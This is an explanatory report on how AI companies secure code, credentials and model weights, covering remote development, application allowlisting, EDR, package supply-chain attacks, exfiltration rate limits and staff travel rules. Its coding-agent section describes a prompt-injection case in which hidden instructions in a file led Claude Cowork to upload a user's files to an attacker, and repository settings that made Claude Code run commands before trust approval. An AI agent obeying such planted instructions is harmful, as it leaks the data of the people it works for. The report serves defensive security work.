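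Some companies combine remote development with thin clients, devices with little local software or storage. Chromebooks, laptops built around Google's web browser, are a common choice.

### How Google moved its code off engineers' machines

Google's practice is well documented, but the accounts describe different stages in different years. In 2013, its engineers did most of their development on Linux workstations at their desks, according to the Google Testing Blog (2013). They also chose a Chromebook, MacBook or Linux laptop, which was handy for meetings.

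Google keeps most of its code in one repository called Piper, which held about two billion lines in January 2015. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016) reports that more than 80% of Piper's users worked through a system called Clients in the Cloud. The system displays the whole repository as a folder on the engineer's machine but keeps the files in Google's data centres. It saves edited files there too. An average workspace held fewer than ten files, because it stored only the files the engineer had changed.

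The remaining users could keep copies on local machines. In online discussions, employees have described a rule against storing source code on laptops, which would still have allowed a copy on an office desktop.

By 2018 more than a quarter of Google's staff used virtual desktops, which are desktop computers that run in a data centre. *An impossible first task at Google*, by former Google engineer sparr, describes a company-wide policy by mid-2021 of giving new staff a Chromebook and a virtual desktop, mainly for security. TechRadar's *Google is making some employees work without the Internet* reports that in 2023 the company tested a stricter measure, removing internet access and administrator rights from fewer than 2% of its workstations, though employees could opt out. The pilot did not include laptops or phones.

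The most recent documentation covers Cloud Workstations, a remote development service that Google sells to other companies. This documentation is good evidence of what an AI company could buy, but not of what Google requires of its own staff in 2026.

Central storage also lets a company record who reads its code. Piper, Google's code repository system, logs every read and write, and Google can restrict individual files, such as those containing business-critical algorithms. But most of the repository was open to all of Google's more than 25,000 developers. Any engineer could still read almost all of the company's code in 2024, according to text/plain's *Coding at Google* (2024). An intruder with one engineer's account could therefore have read far more code than that engineer needed, even if the engineer's laptop held none.

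### What each kind of connection leaves on the laptop

With a streamed desktop, every program runs on the remote machine. The laptop receives pictures of the remote screen and sends back key presses and mouse movements. Google Cloud's *Set up Chrome Remote Desktop for Linux on Compute Engine*, last reviewed in May 2025, describes one version, in which the engineer signs in with a Google account.

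A browser editor runs partly in the laptop's web browser. The server sends the text of each file the engineer opens, so the browser holds that text in memory and may cache some of it.

In the third option, the engineer runs an ordinary editor on the laptop and connects it to the server, often through SSH, an encrypted connection for controlling another computer. The server stores and runs the code, but the editor may save unfinished changes and logs on the laptop. Its extensions (small add-on programs) may also run on the laptop with the engineer's permissions.

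| | Streamed desktop | Browser editor | Local editor, remote execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | Pictures of the screen, in memory | Text of open files, in memory and perhaps in the cache | Open files, unfinished changes and logs, some of them on disk |
| Credentials | The session for the remote desktop | Session tokens in the browser | SSH keys or tokens, often on disk |
| Clipboard and file transfer | Can carry data to the laptop unless the company turns them off | Copying and downloading work unless the company blocks them | Hard to restrict, because the editor is a program on the laptop |
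| AI coding assistant | Normally runs on the remote machine and keeps its login there | Usually runs on the server, though a separate web assistant leaves a token in the browser | May run on the laptop, with its own login and saved conversations |

When Google Cloud launched Cloud Workstations, it said that no source code or data would move to local machines or stay on them. This can be true of the repository as a whole, but any code an engineer views has to reach the laptop to be displayed. The service works with both browser and local editors, so how much code remains on the laptop depends on which editors the customer allows. Google Cloud's *Help secure the Cloud Workstations API using Chrome Enterprise Premium* describes browser controls that help stop engineers from taking code out of a browser editor. These controls don't cover every connection method, so a company that relies on them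 has to block the others.

### Coding assistants and their logins

AI coding assistants can put valuable credentials back on a laptop that holds no code. Programs such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read and change a project's files and run commands. When an engineer signs in to one on the laptop, the program usually saves a login credential there.

Codex saves its login details either in a plain text file or in the operating system's credential store, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in June. OpenAI warns users to treat the file like a password because it contains access tokens. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes an earlier attack on this file, in which a package for Codex users had been stealing their tokens for a month. The attackers also offered an Android app that ran the package and sent the stolen logins to the same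 server.

A month earlier, an employee of GitHub, which hosts other companies' code, had installed a poisoned extension for the VS Code editor. The attackers copied 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories and collected credentials from password vaults, Claude Code settings and Amazon's cloud. Keeping repositories off the laptop would not stop such a theft if the laptop still held credentials for them.

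Criminals now routinely look for these logins. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes malware with a module that targets eight development tools, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. For several of them, it takes the local database of session and workspace data. That database could contain fragments of code from a server even if the engineer never downloaded a file.

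It is less clear how many engineers have lost an assistant's login this way. In September 2026 the identity company Okta analysed stolen data from 5,871 infected machines. Engenious reports that Okta found 44,791 unique tokens in a common format and tied 555 of them to AI services. Even if each came from a different machine, fewer than one machine in ten held a token tied to an AI service. The count does not show how many tokens still worked or how many belonged to professional engineers.

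An AI company can keep these logins off laptops by running the assistant on the remote machine. But an infected assistant or extension would then run on the same machine as the code. Cutting that machine off from the open internet, as in Google's 2023 pilot, would make it harder for such a program to send anything out. Engineers would then need another way to install software packages, preferably from a collection the company has checked.

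### A stolen laptop and a hijacked one

A thief who steals a researcher's switched-off laptop and gets past the disk encryption may find cached text, unfinished changes, SSH keys and tokens. The company can cancel the keys and tokens as soon as the researcher reports the theft, so the lasting loss is whatever code or text the laptop had saved, which may be nothing if the researcher used a streamed desktop.

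An intruder with live control of the laptop can do much more. They can see the screen, use the open session and steal its token, which is what the thieves took at Safe. If the engineer can start a training run or approve a colleague's change to the code, so can the intruder.

Turning off the clipboard and file downloads slows the theft of code but doesn't prevent it. A program that scrolled through 60 lines a second and saved a picture of each screen could capture two million lines in just over nine hours. But the program would have to open every file, so a server that logs each read could raise an alarm long before the program finished.

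| Risk | Does remote development remove it? | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A thief or border officer copies code from the disk | Mostly, and best with a streamed desktop | Disk encryption, and quick cancellation of keys and tokens |
| An intruder reads code through the open session | No | Narrow access to files, logs that someone checks, and short sessions |
| An intruder changes code as the engineer | No | Approval by a second person on a separate device |
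| An intruder uses the engineer's access to copy weights | No | Restricted access to the weights and a limit on outgoing data |

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Weights are so large that limiting outgoing data can protect them. Without a limit, copying one terabyte at 100 megabits per second, a common speed for an office or home connection, takes about 22 hours. An intruder who started on a Friday evening could finish before the office reopened on Monday.

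For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending out one terabyte would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years. RAND describes the limit as about 100 bits per second, but 400 kilobytes an hour is closer to 890. The 285 years are based on the higher figure, so the discrepancy doesn't weaken the case for the limit.

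A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could copy only 4 bits of each weight and still get a model that performs well. It also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give the thief dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate "experts". If the terabyte holds 16-bit weights, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 gigabytes, and a quarter of that is 62.5 gigabytes.

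The table compares the full weights with this reduced copy and with two million lines of source code, assuming 40 bytes a line. It also includes another RAND example, a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights, 1 terabyte | Reduced copy, 62.5 gigabytes | Source code, 80 megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 6 seconds |
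| 1 gigabyte a month from each of 50 accounts | 20 months | About 5 weeks | Within one account's monthly quota |
| 1 gigabyte a month from one account | 83 years | 5 years | Within the monthly quota |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 18 years | 8 days |

The monthly quota works well against an intruder with one account, but much less well against one who controls many. If all 50 accounts used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1% of the weights a year. A company that sets individual quotas therefore also needs a limit on combined output that is much lower than the sum of those quotas.

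Even the strictest of these limits would let an intruder take two million lines of source code in just over a week.

The company also has to put the limit between the server that holds the weights and the machine on which the engineer writes code. Slowing the laptop's own connection would achieve little, because the data need not pass through it, as the LastPass theft showed. A streamed desktop also can't work at 400 kilobytes an hour, because one compressed picture of the screen might take 100 kilobytes.

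The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. The arithmetic supports the first group's view on slowing theft, provided that every route out of the server has a limit, but it doesn't show how much research would suffer.

### The costs to researchers

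Distance causes a delay that faster equipment can't remove. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 85 milliseconds to travel the 17,000 kilometres or more from London to San Francisco and back. With a streamed desktop, a researcher in London using a server in San Francisco waits at least that long to see each typed letter. An editor running in the browser or on the laptop displays the letter at once, and the researcher waits only when opening files or running code. Google's virtual desktops could move to data centres closer to travelling staff, shortening the delay.

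Working offline is even harder. Google's engineers had to be online to get the full benefit of their cloud tools. On a flight without internet, or in a country that blocks the company's VPN, a researcher with a thin client can do very little. Letting researchers keep a few chosen files on the laptop would solve this but bring back part of the risk.

Remote development often makes large jobs easier. A researcher whose data is already on the server doesn't have to spend 22 hours downloading a terabyte. In an example from text/plain, building the Chrome browser took 46 minutes on a workstation and 6 minutes with remote machines. The speedup came from the extra computing power, so an engineer with an office workstation could get it too.

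Remote development can make it harder to debug software on physical devices. A Google engineer, sparr, needed to test software on a phone, but the phone was plugged into a Chromebook and the debugging tools were on a virtual desktop. Google had a program that could connect a phone to a physical computer elsewhere on the network, but it did not work with the virtual desktop. sparr spent months asking other teams for a solution.

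RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings require full access to the weights, which its restricted interfaces do not allow. A company would have to adapt the tools or provide a separate, isolated network for this work. Otherwise researchers will ask for exceptions, and each exception gives an intruder another possible way to reach the weights.

### Why an ordinary laptop should not administer the servers

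A remote environment does not make the laptop trustworthy. *Security architecture anti-patterns* (2019), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against "browse-up", which means managing a system from a device that is less trusted than the system. The guide treats any device that browses the web or opens outside email as untrusted.

Companies often try to solve the problem with a jump box, a server that every administrator has to pass through. According to the NCSC, this helps them monitor what administrators do, but can't confirm that the person using the laptop is the administrator. Malware may have stolen the administrator's password, or may take over the remote session after the administrator passes a two-factor check.

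An engineer who reads email on the same laptop they use to change the protections around model weights is browsing up, even if the laptop stores nothing. A Chromebook makes the first break-in harder because it runs less software, but it still opens web pages, so it does not meet the agency's standard either.

The agency recommends the reverse, which it calls "browse-down". The administrator works on a clean device and opens web pages and outside email only on a separate virtual or remote machine, which they connect to from the clean device. If a web page infects the separate machine, the malware has no administrative access to the servers and would need another exploit to reach the clean device.

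This advice is still current. NCSC's *Privileged access workstations* (2025) set out new principles for such devices, and the European standards body ETSI followed with a technical specification, *Privileged Access Workstations* (2026). The UK's Department for Work and Pensions requires dedicated workstations only for its two highest-risk levels of administration.

An AI company could similarly give most researchers a managed laptop or Chromebook with a remote environment, and give dedicated workstations to the few people who can change access to the weights or the limits on outgoing data. Administrators of the remote development service also need dedicated workstations, because once all the code is on that service, an attacker who hijacks one administrator's account may be able to open every engineer's workspace.

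## Application allowlisting and detection on research machines

Even if a laptop stores no code, an intruder's program running on it can use whatever the engineer has open. Application allowlisting is meant to block any program the employer hasn't approved, so an intruder has to get the malware approved or run it inside an approved program.

### What Anthropic has published about its employees' devices

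A non-binding plan from October 2024, included in Anthropic's online history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), called for allowlisting on every endpoint and a strict approval process for software employees wanted to install. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced allowlisting. It says that allowlisting and EDR, software that records activity on a device and flags attacks, together block "less sophisticated malware" on the company's devices. This is a modest claim, and the security standard did not cover nation-state-level attackers. Anthropic also said it still had to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, but did not say whether any of them involved allowlisting.

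Anthropic used stronger wording in its February 2026 risk report, where it wrote that only pre-approved software can run on employee devices and that this can block malware however it arrives. Other controls limit the use of credentials stolen from a laptop. Only approved, company-managed devices can sign in to systems that hold weights, and sensitive operations fail if requested from outside approved network locations. Staff with privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour.

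Anthropic's next risk report still listed allowlisting as one of ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders can't know whether allowlisting has one. States with new zero-day chains remained out of scope, and Anthropic said no frontier AI developer could yet protect its weights against them. Anthropic's security goals, published in October, include broadly hardening its internal systems by July 2027 but give no detail about laptops.

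### How Santa decides whether a program may run

In its reports, Anthropic does not name the allowlisting product it uses. Santa, an open-source tool for Macs that began at Google, is a well-documented example of how allowlisting works. Its creators now maintain it at North Pole Security.

When someone starts a program, Santa intercepts the launch before any of the program's code runs. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* explains that Santa then looks for a matching rule, beginning with the most specific kind. Many rules rely on code signing. A developer signs a program with a cryptographic key, and a certificate from Apple ties that key to the developer's account.

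| What the rule matches | What it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| File hash, a fingerprint of the whole file | One exact version of one program | Every update needs a new rule |
| Signing ID, combined with the developer's identity | All versions of one app | The employer trusts updates it has not seen |
| Signing certificate | Everything signed with that certificate | A thief who steals the signing key can sign malware that passes |
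| Team ID, Apple's identifier for a developer account | Everything from that developer | It admits apps the employer never considered |

An employer can combine these rules, for example by allowing everything from one developer by Team ID and blocking that developer's cloud storage app with a narrower rule.

If no rule or folder setting applies to a program, the result depends on Santa's mode. Monitor mode, the default, allows the program and records it. Lockdown mode blocks it. Standalone mode holds it until the user approves it with a fingerprint, security key or password.

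Only Lockdown mode is allowlisting in the strict sense. Monitor mode lets an employer learn what staff run before blocking anything, but it also lets malware run, and the log helps only afterwards. Standalone mode leaves the decision about whether to run a program to the person the attacker is trying to deceive. The developer at Safe wanted to run the fake stock simulator and might well have approved it.

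Santa has a limited time to respond to each launch. In Lockdown mode, an employer can choose to deny the launch if time runs out or Santa can't read the file, according to North Pole Security's *Config Generator*. This is safer, but North Pole Security warns that strict settings may also block short-lived files that engineers' tools create while building a program.

Engineers also create new programs all day that aren't on the allowlist. Santa lets the employer mark a compiler, which turns source code into a program, as trusted. Any program that compiler produces may then run on the same machine for six months. North Pole Security says such methods let tens of thousands of engineers at Google keep working. But a downloaded package may also contain source code, and a program the compiler builds from it would get the same approval.

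### A malicious package on a machine that allows Python

Santa checks compiled programs but not scripts, partly because many applications generate temporary scripts that nobody could list in advance, according to North Pole Security's *Santa*. This gap is especially serious on research machines because AI researchers do much of their work in Python. Their employer has to approve the Python program, and approving it also allows any script it runs. The same applies to a shell, the program that runs typed commands.

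Suppose a researcher whose Mac runs Santa in Lockdown mode installs a package from PyPI, the main public collection of Python code, to plot training results. The package works, but someone has hidden malicious code in it.

| What the malicious code does | What Santa checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when the researcher installs or first uses the package | Python, which the employer has approved | It runs |
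| Looks for cloud keys and session tokens in the researcher's files | Nothing, because no new program starts | It finds whatever the researcher's account can read |
| Sends them to the attacker's server | Nothing, if Python makes the connection itself | The credentials leave the laptop |
| Downloads a compiled program and tries to start it | The new program, which matches no rule | Santa blocks and logs it |
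| Loads a compiled library into Python instead | Nothing, because a library is not a separate launch | It runs, unless macOS's own protections stop it |

Santa blocks the downloaded program, which could have given the attacker lasting control of the laptop. But an attacker who wanted only a cloud key has already stolen it by the time Santa blocks the program.

Santa can also control which programs may open particular files, so the employer could use it to block Python from opening the cloud keys. Legitimate Python scripts that need those keys would then stop working. Moving the keys and the Python work to a remote machine with restricted internet access avoids this conflict.

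Malicious packages have used both compiled programs and scripts. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes a September attack through PyPI and its JavaScript equivalent, npm. The packages delivered a program written in Go, a compiled language, to steal cloud and source code credentials. Lockdown mode is designed to stop unknown programs like this one from starting.

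Some companies block the scripts that packages run during installation. *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a package that this would not have stopped, because the malicious code ran when a program used the package. The package had recorded millions of downloads, so a high download count is poor evidence that a package is safe.

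Anthropic's 2024 plan included scanning every incoming package, but attackers are making that harder. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys to Unlock Hidden* (2026) reported in December on malware that stayed locked unless other Python packages were present, so a scanner that examined one package alone might miss it.

### The package attacks that reached OpenAI

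OpenAI has confirmed that two attacks of this kind affected it in 2026. The first, on 31 March, came through Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attackers hijacked the maintainer's account and published two versions containing a backdoor for Windows, macOS and Linux. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that a malicious version of Axios ran in an automated job for signing the company's Mac apps, rather than on an employee's device. The job had access to a signing certificate. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

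The second attack did reach employees. On 11 May, a hacking group called TeamPCP published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, SecurityWeek reported. The wider campaign that day included more than 170 packages. The malware is known as Mini Shai-Hulud, after a worm that spread through npm in September 2025.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attack affected two employee devices. OpenAI found that the attackers had accessed some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and had taken a limited number of credentials from those repositories. It says they took no other code or information, and it found no sign that they had used the credentials. OpenAI did not say what jobs the employees had or whether the devices used allowlisting.

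The repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. Someone with one of these certificates and its key could sign malware as OpenAI, and other companies' allowlists would let it run if they trust the certificate or OpenAI's Team ID. Santa does not check whether a certificate's issuer has revoked it.

macOS has its own defence. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarization under the old certificate (notarization is Apple's check of software distributed outside its store), so Macs would block newly signed malware by default. An employer that trusts OpenAI by Team ID could also add a Santa rule against the old certificate, because Santa applies certificate rules before Team ID rules.

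After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun to set a minimum release age, which stops a computer from installing package versions until they have been public for a certain time. The two devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The malicious Axios versions were online for only a few hours, according to SecurityWeek, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out. But a delay works only if someone else finds the malware first, and urgent security fixes need an exception.

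Checking who published a package would have been less effective. Anthropic's 2024 plan required packages to carry records of their origin. According to Adventures in Nodeland, a software developer's blog, the Axios attacker used the real maintainer's session, so such a record could have named the maintainer as the publisher. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* adds that the TanStack malware could reportedly create valid records under a recognised standard.

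States use these methods too. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Amazon linked a surge of attacks through public packages to a North Korean group. By late November, researchers had found traces of PolinRider, another campaign linked to North Korea, in at least 7,609 GitHub repositories.

ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) explains how PolinRider spreads. Malware on a developer's machine uses the developer's GitHub access to rewrite earlier changes to the code, keeping the original author, message and date. A colleague looking at the history would see nothing new. The latest version adds a 58-line Python script that fetches more code, and an allowlist that approves Python would let the script run.

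### What EDR records and what it misses

EDR could catch parts of the attack that Santa lets through. It typically records which programs start, what started them, which files they change and which servers they contact. If Python reads a cloud key and then connects to an unfamiliar server, EDR can alert the security team, which can cut the laptop off from the network. But a researcher's own script for uploading results may do much the same thing.

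On Macs, EDR products are mostly limited to the events that Apple's Endpoint Security interface reports. They can record that Python opened a file, but not everything the script did with the contents in memory. On Linux, an EDR product must be compatible with the machine's kernel version, and research machines may run unusual versions to support their graphics processors. A company may also leave EDR off machines where it slows training, which lets an intruder work there unobserved.

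Virtual machines create another blind spot. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer to limit the damage it could do. This isolation also prevents EDR from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, which appears only as one opaque process. Administrators can collect activity logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Malware inside a virtual machine on a researcher's laptop could be just as hard to detect.

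Detection also needs someone to respond, as the AISI and CISA tests showed, though neither measured how much the EDR software itself contributed.

The security software is also a valuable target because it runs with high privileges on every laptop and often lets administrators run commands remotely. An attacker who hijacks an administrator's account may not need to break into each laptop. The server that distributes Santa's rules carries a similar risk, since one new rule could approve the attacker's program on every Mac.

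In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's EDR software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, but a malicious update could spread just as widely. Companies can reduce the risk by giving the administrators of allowlisting and detection tools dedicated workstations, requiring a second person to approve changes to the tools' rules, and trying each update on a few devices first.

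### Updates, administrator rights, extensions and USB storage

Some simpler settings close off routes into a laptop or limit what malware can do there.

| Setting | What it helps prevent | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for security updates | N-day attacks, such as APT29's attacks on outdated phones | Zero-day attacks |
| No local administrator rights | Malware that adds a false root certificate or turns off security software | Theft of keys and tokens that the employee's own account can read |
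| Approved browser extensions only | Extensions that read web pages or steal session cookies | A malicious update to an approved extension |
| Blocked USB storage | Copying files to a USB stick, or opening malware from one | USB devices that pose as keyboards |

A deadline for updates works only if missing it has consequences. In 2024, Anthropic planned to restrict access for any device that fell behind on critical updates until it had installed them.

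An employer should install operating system updates quickly but hold most new versions of public packages until they reach a minimum release age. An operating system update comes from one known company and often fixes flaws that attackers are already using. A new package version rarely fixes anything urgent, and it may come from a single volunteer whose account someone has hijacked.

Removing administrator rights causes the most friction on research machines, because researchers often need to install drivers and tools. An employer can grant the rights for a few minutes at a time or install the software on researchers' behalf. Without these rights, malware in a Python package can still steal credentials, but it is less able to hide from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software.

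Controlling browser extensions is directly useful against PolinRider, which has spread partly through a Chrome extension installed from outside Google's store. Workshop, North Pole Security's management server for Santa, can block USB sticks and SD cards.

### Coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code run new commands all day, largely through shells and Python, which the employer has already approved. They search folders, read settings, install packages and contact servers, as an intruder would. This makes it hard for a security team to define normal activity.

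Suppose, for illustration, that 500 engineers each run 200 commands a day and the EDR wrongly flags one command in 1,000. The security team gets 100 false alarms a day. If agents raise the number of commands to 4,000 per engineer, the team gets 2,000 false alarms a day. The team would then have to make the EDR less sensitive or leave many alarms unread.

Asking the engineer to approve each command doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. It then added a sandbox, which lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. This cut approval requests by 84%.

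Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted a folder. In the simplest case, an attacker added a settings file to a repository, and Claude Code ran the commands in it on startup. Anthropic now delays this step until the user has agreed to trust the folder. The company also concluded from an internal phishing exercise that limiting the agent's file access and outgoing connections is the only reliable defence when an employee unknowingly gives it harmful instructions.

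Since version 2026.9, Santa can label each run of Claude Code and every program it starts, if the employer also uses Workshop. The employer could apply stricter rules to the agent than to the engineer, such as requiring a touch on a security key before the agent opens a cloud administration tool. The labels would also help investigators separate the agent's commands from the engineer's, but investigators could not tell from them whether the agent was following the engineer's instructions or an attacker's.

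Clinton (2026) warns in *Zero risk isn't the job* that if a company refuses employees' requests to use agents, they will use them in secret, without monitoring. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Anthropic sells such agents, but the compromise of the LastPass engineer's home computer shows what can happen on devices an employer doesn't control. Instead of banning agents, a company can provide an approved one on a remote machine that holds only the credentials for the task and can contact only a short list of servers. Attackers may still be able to steal data through an allowed server. In one reported attack, hidden instructions in a file made Claude Cowork upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, through an Anthropic address that the product needed to reach.

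## Device and travel rules reported at AI companies in the United States and China

Anthropic has described its allowlisting in its own reports, but most of what outsiders know about security rules at AI companies comes from journalists citing anonymous sources. These accounts cover offices and research projects more than laptops and phones. The strictest travel rule in these accounts is from China, where researchers at DeepSeek and other AI companies have reportedly had to hand over their passports.

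### Which device and travel rules are public

A limited search of news coverage found no rule at an American AI company about which phones or laptops employees may take abroad. The search did not cover xAI, nor did it include the companies' safety frameworks, job advertisements or the "trust" pages that describe their security to customers, so such rules may well be public. Companies also have a reason to keep them private, because a published list of the countries where employees must use loaner devices would help a foreign intelligence service plan around the rule.

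Anthropic's published rules on managed devices and approved network locations come closest. Under these rules, an employee with a private laptop in a hotel room can't access the model weights. It is unclear whether an employee in the same room could access them with a managed laptop connected to a company VPN.

The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that top AI companies require privacy screens on public transport. These filters stop people nearby from reading a laptop at an angle. This is the only reported rule about using a device on the move, and the evidence for it is weak because the Korea Daily doesn't name the companies and gets the name and age of an arrested OpenAI engineer wrong.

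A company's published rule is better documented than one a journalist learns about from an unnamed employee. A company's statement to a newspaper falls in between because it is on the record but usually vague. Even a published rule shows only what the company requires, and employees may not follow it.

### OpenAI: compartments, offline computers and a shared code repository

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had split its research into compartments, a policy known as information tenting. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for the o1 model, developed under the codename Strawberry, could discuss it in shared parts of the office. Some staff found the policy almost impossible to work with, and one person said that people "had everything or nothing". OpenAI has since refined the policy.

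According to the same newspaper report, OpenAI employees have to scan their fingerprints to enter some areas, and the company keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never go online. It also blocks connections to outside networks unless someone has explicitly approved them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* explains that this last measure is meant to keep model weights from leaking.

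Malware on an offline computer can't send data out over the internet, although a person could still carry data away. Blocking connections by default is less strict than keeping a computer offline, but it suits machines that need some internet access. It is unclear whether OpenAI's block also applies to laptops on hotel or home networks, where employees are most exposed.

McKay writes that the changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and were not a response to any one incident. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Fingerprint scanners and offline computers would not prevent distillation, because any customer can get the answers. If DeepSeek prompted the changes, they protect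 OpenAI mainly from other kinds of theft.

A later account suggests that the compartments had gaps. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, relies on five unnamed people who said that staff had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, as Google does, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and the chat service Slack.

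The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them. A rule against discussing Strawberry in the cafeteria would not have kept it secret from an intruder who could read about it in the code.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may have protected its most important projects well and left many others open. Outsiders can't tell which projects are protected.

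OpenAI now seems to be putting more effort into security. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, is more sceptical, and wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. He is one of the few named critics, although he was describing the industry's incentives rather than a particular failure.

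OpenAI also advises its employees on how to behave outside the office. dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), another summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, lists warnings about sexual approaches by spies, offers of money for secrets and eavesdropping in cafés. OpenAI recommends that staff avoid wearing its logo outside, and tells them to leave nothing on office whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner. The Korea Daily adds that one briefing described how Russia sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men.

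In November 2026 the Financial Times, citing a person familiar with OpenAI's plans, reported further changes to the company's offices. Constantin writes that OpenAI now has turnstiles and walled-off "tented spaces", and separates private meeting rooms from public ones, with different access rules for each. Walls and turnstiles limit who can overhear a conversation or plant a device, but they don't stop spyware on the phone of someone who is allowed in. None of the accounts mentions a rule about leaving phones outside.

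### Anthropic: false applicants and pressure on staff

In the filing for its November 2026 share offering, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. Device security can't address this risk, because a spy hired this way would receive a hardware key, a legitimate account and a managed laptop with the same allowlisting and encryption as everyone else's.

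The filing also warns that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Constantin reports that some of Anthropic's recruits from American intelligence fill "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own staff. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. It did not say how it monitors employees' devices.

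Counterintelligence hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI has grown quickly. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI was still advertising for a senior security investigator with counterintelligence skills, and Anthropic for an engineer to work on threat intelligence.

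These figures measure recruitment rather than protection, and they depend on how Revelio classifies jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December Financial Times report in which two unnamed people placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3, a level that does not reliably keep out state hackers.

### Google and Meta

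The Korea Daily reports that since 2018 Google has used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious patterns in employees' activity and in records of which documents they open. The reports about Google cover the whole company, and none describes a separate device or travel rule at Google DeepMind, its AI research arm.

Such a system can catch some thefts that device security misses. In 2024 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for allegedly moving AI trade secrets from Google's network to his personal account. The indictment alleged that he was also secretly working with Chinese AI companies. Employees who copy files with a legitimate login don't need malware, so an allowlist won't stop them. The company has to restrict uploads to personal accounts or notice that an employee is opening unusual files. It is unclear whether Facade had flagged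 Ding.

The Financial Times reported that Meta employees outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter the lab's Menlo Park offices, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. As with OpenAI's tented spaces, the information came from an unnamed person. It doesn't cover what the lab's researchers take home or abroad.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on charges of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the prosecutors' account.

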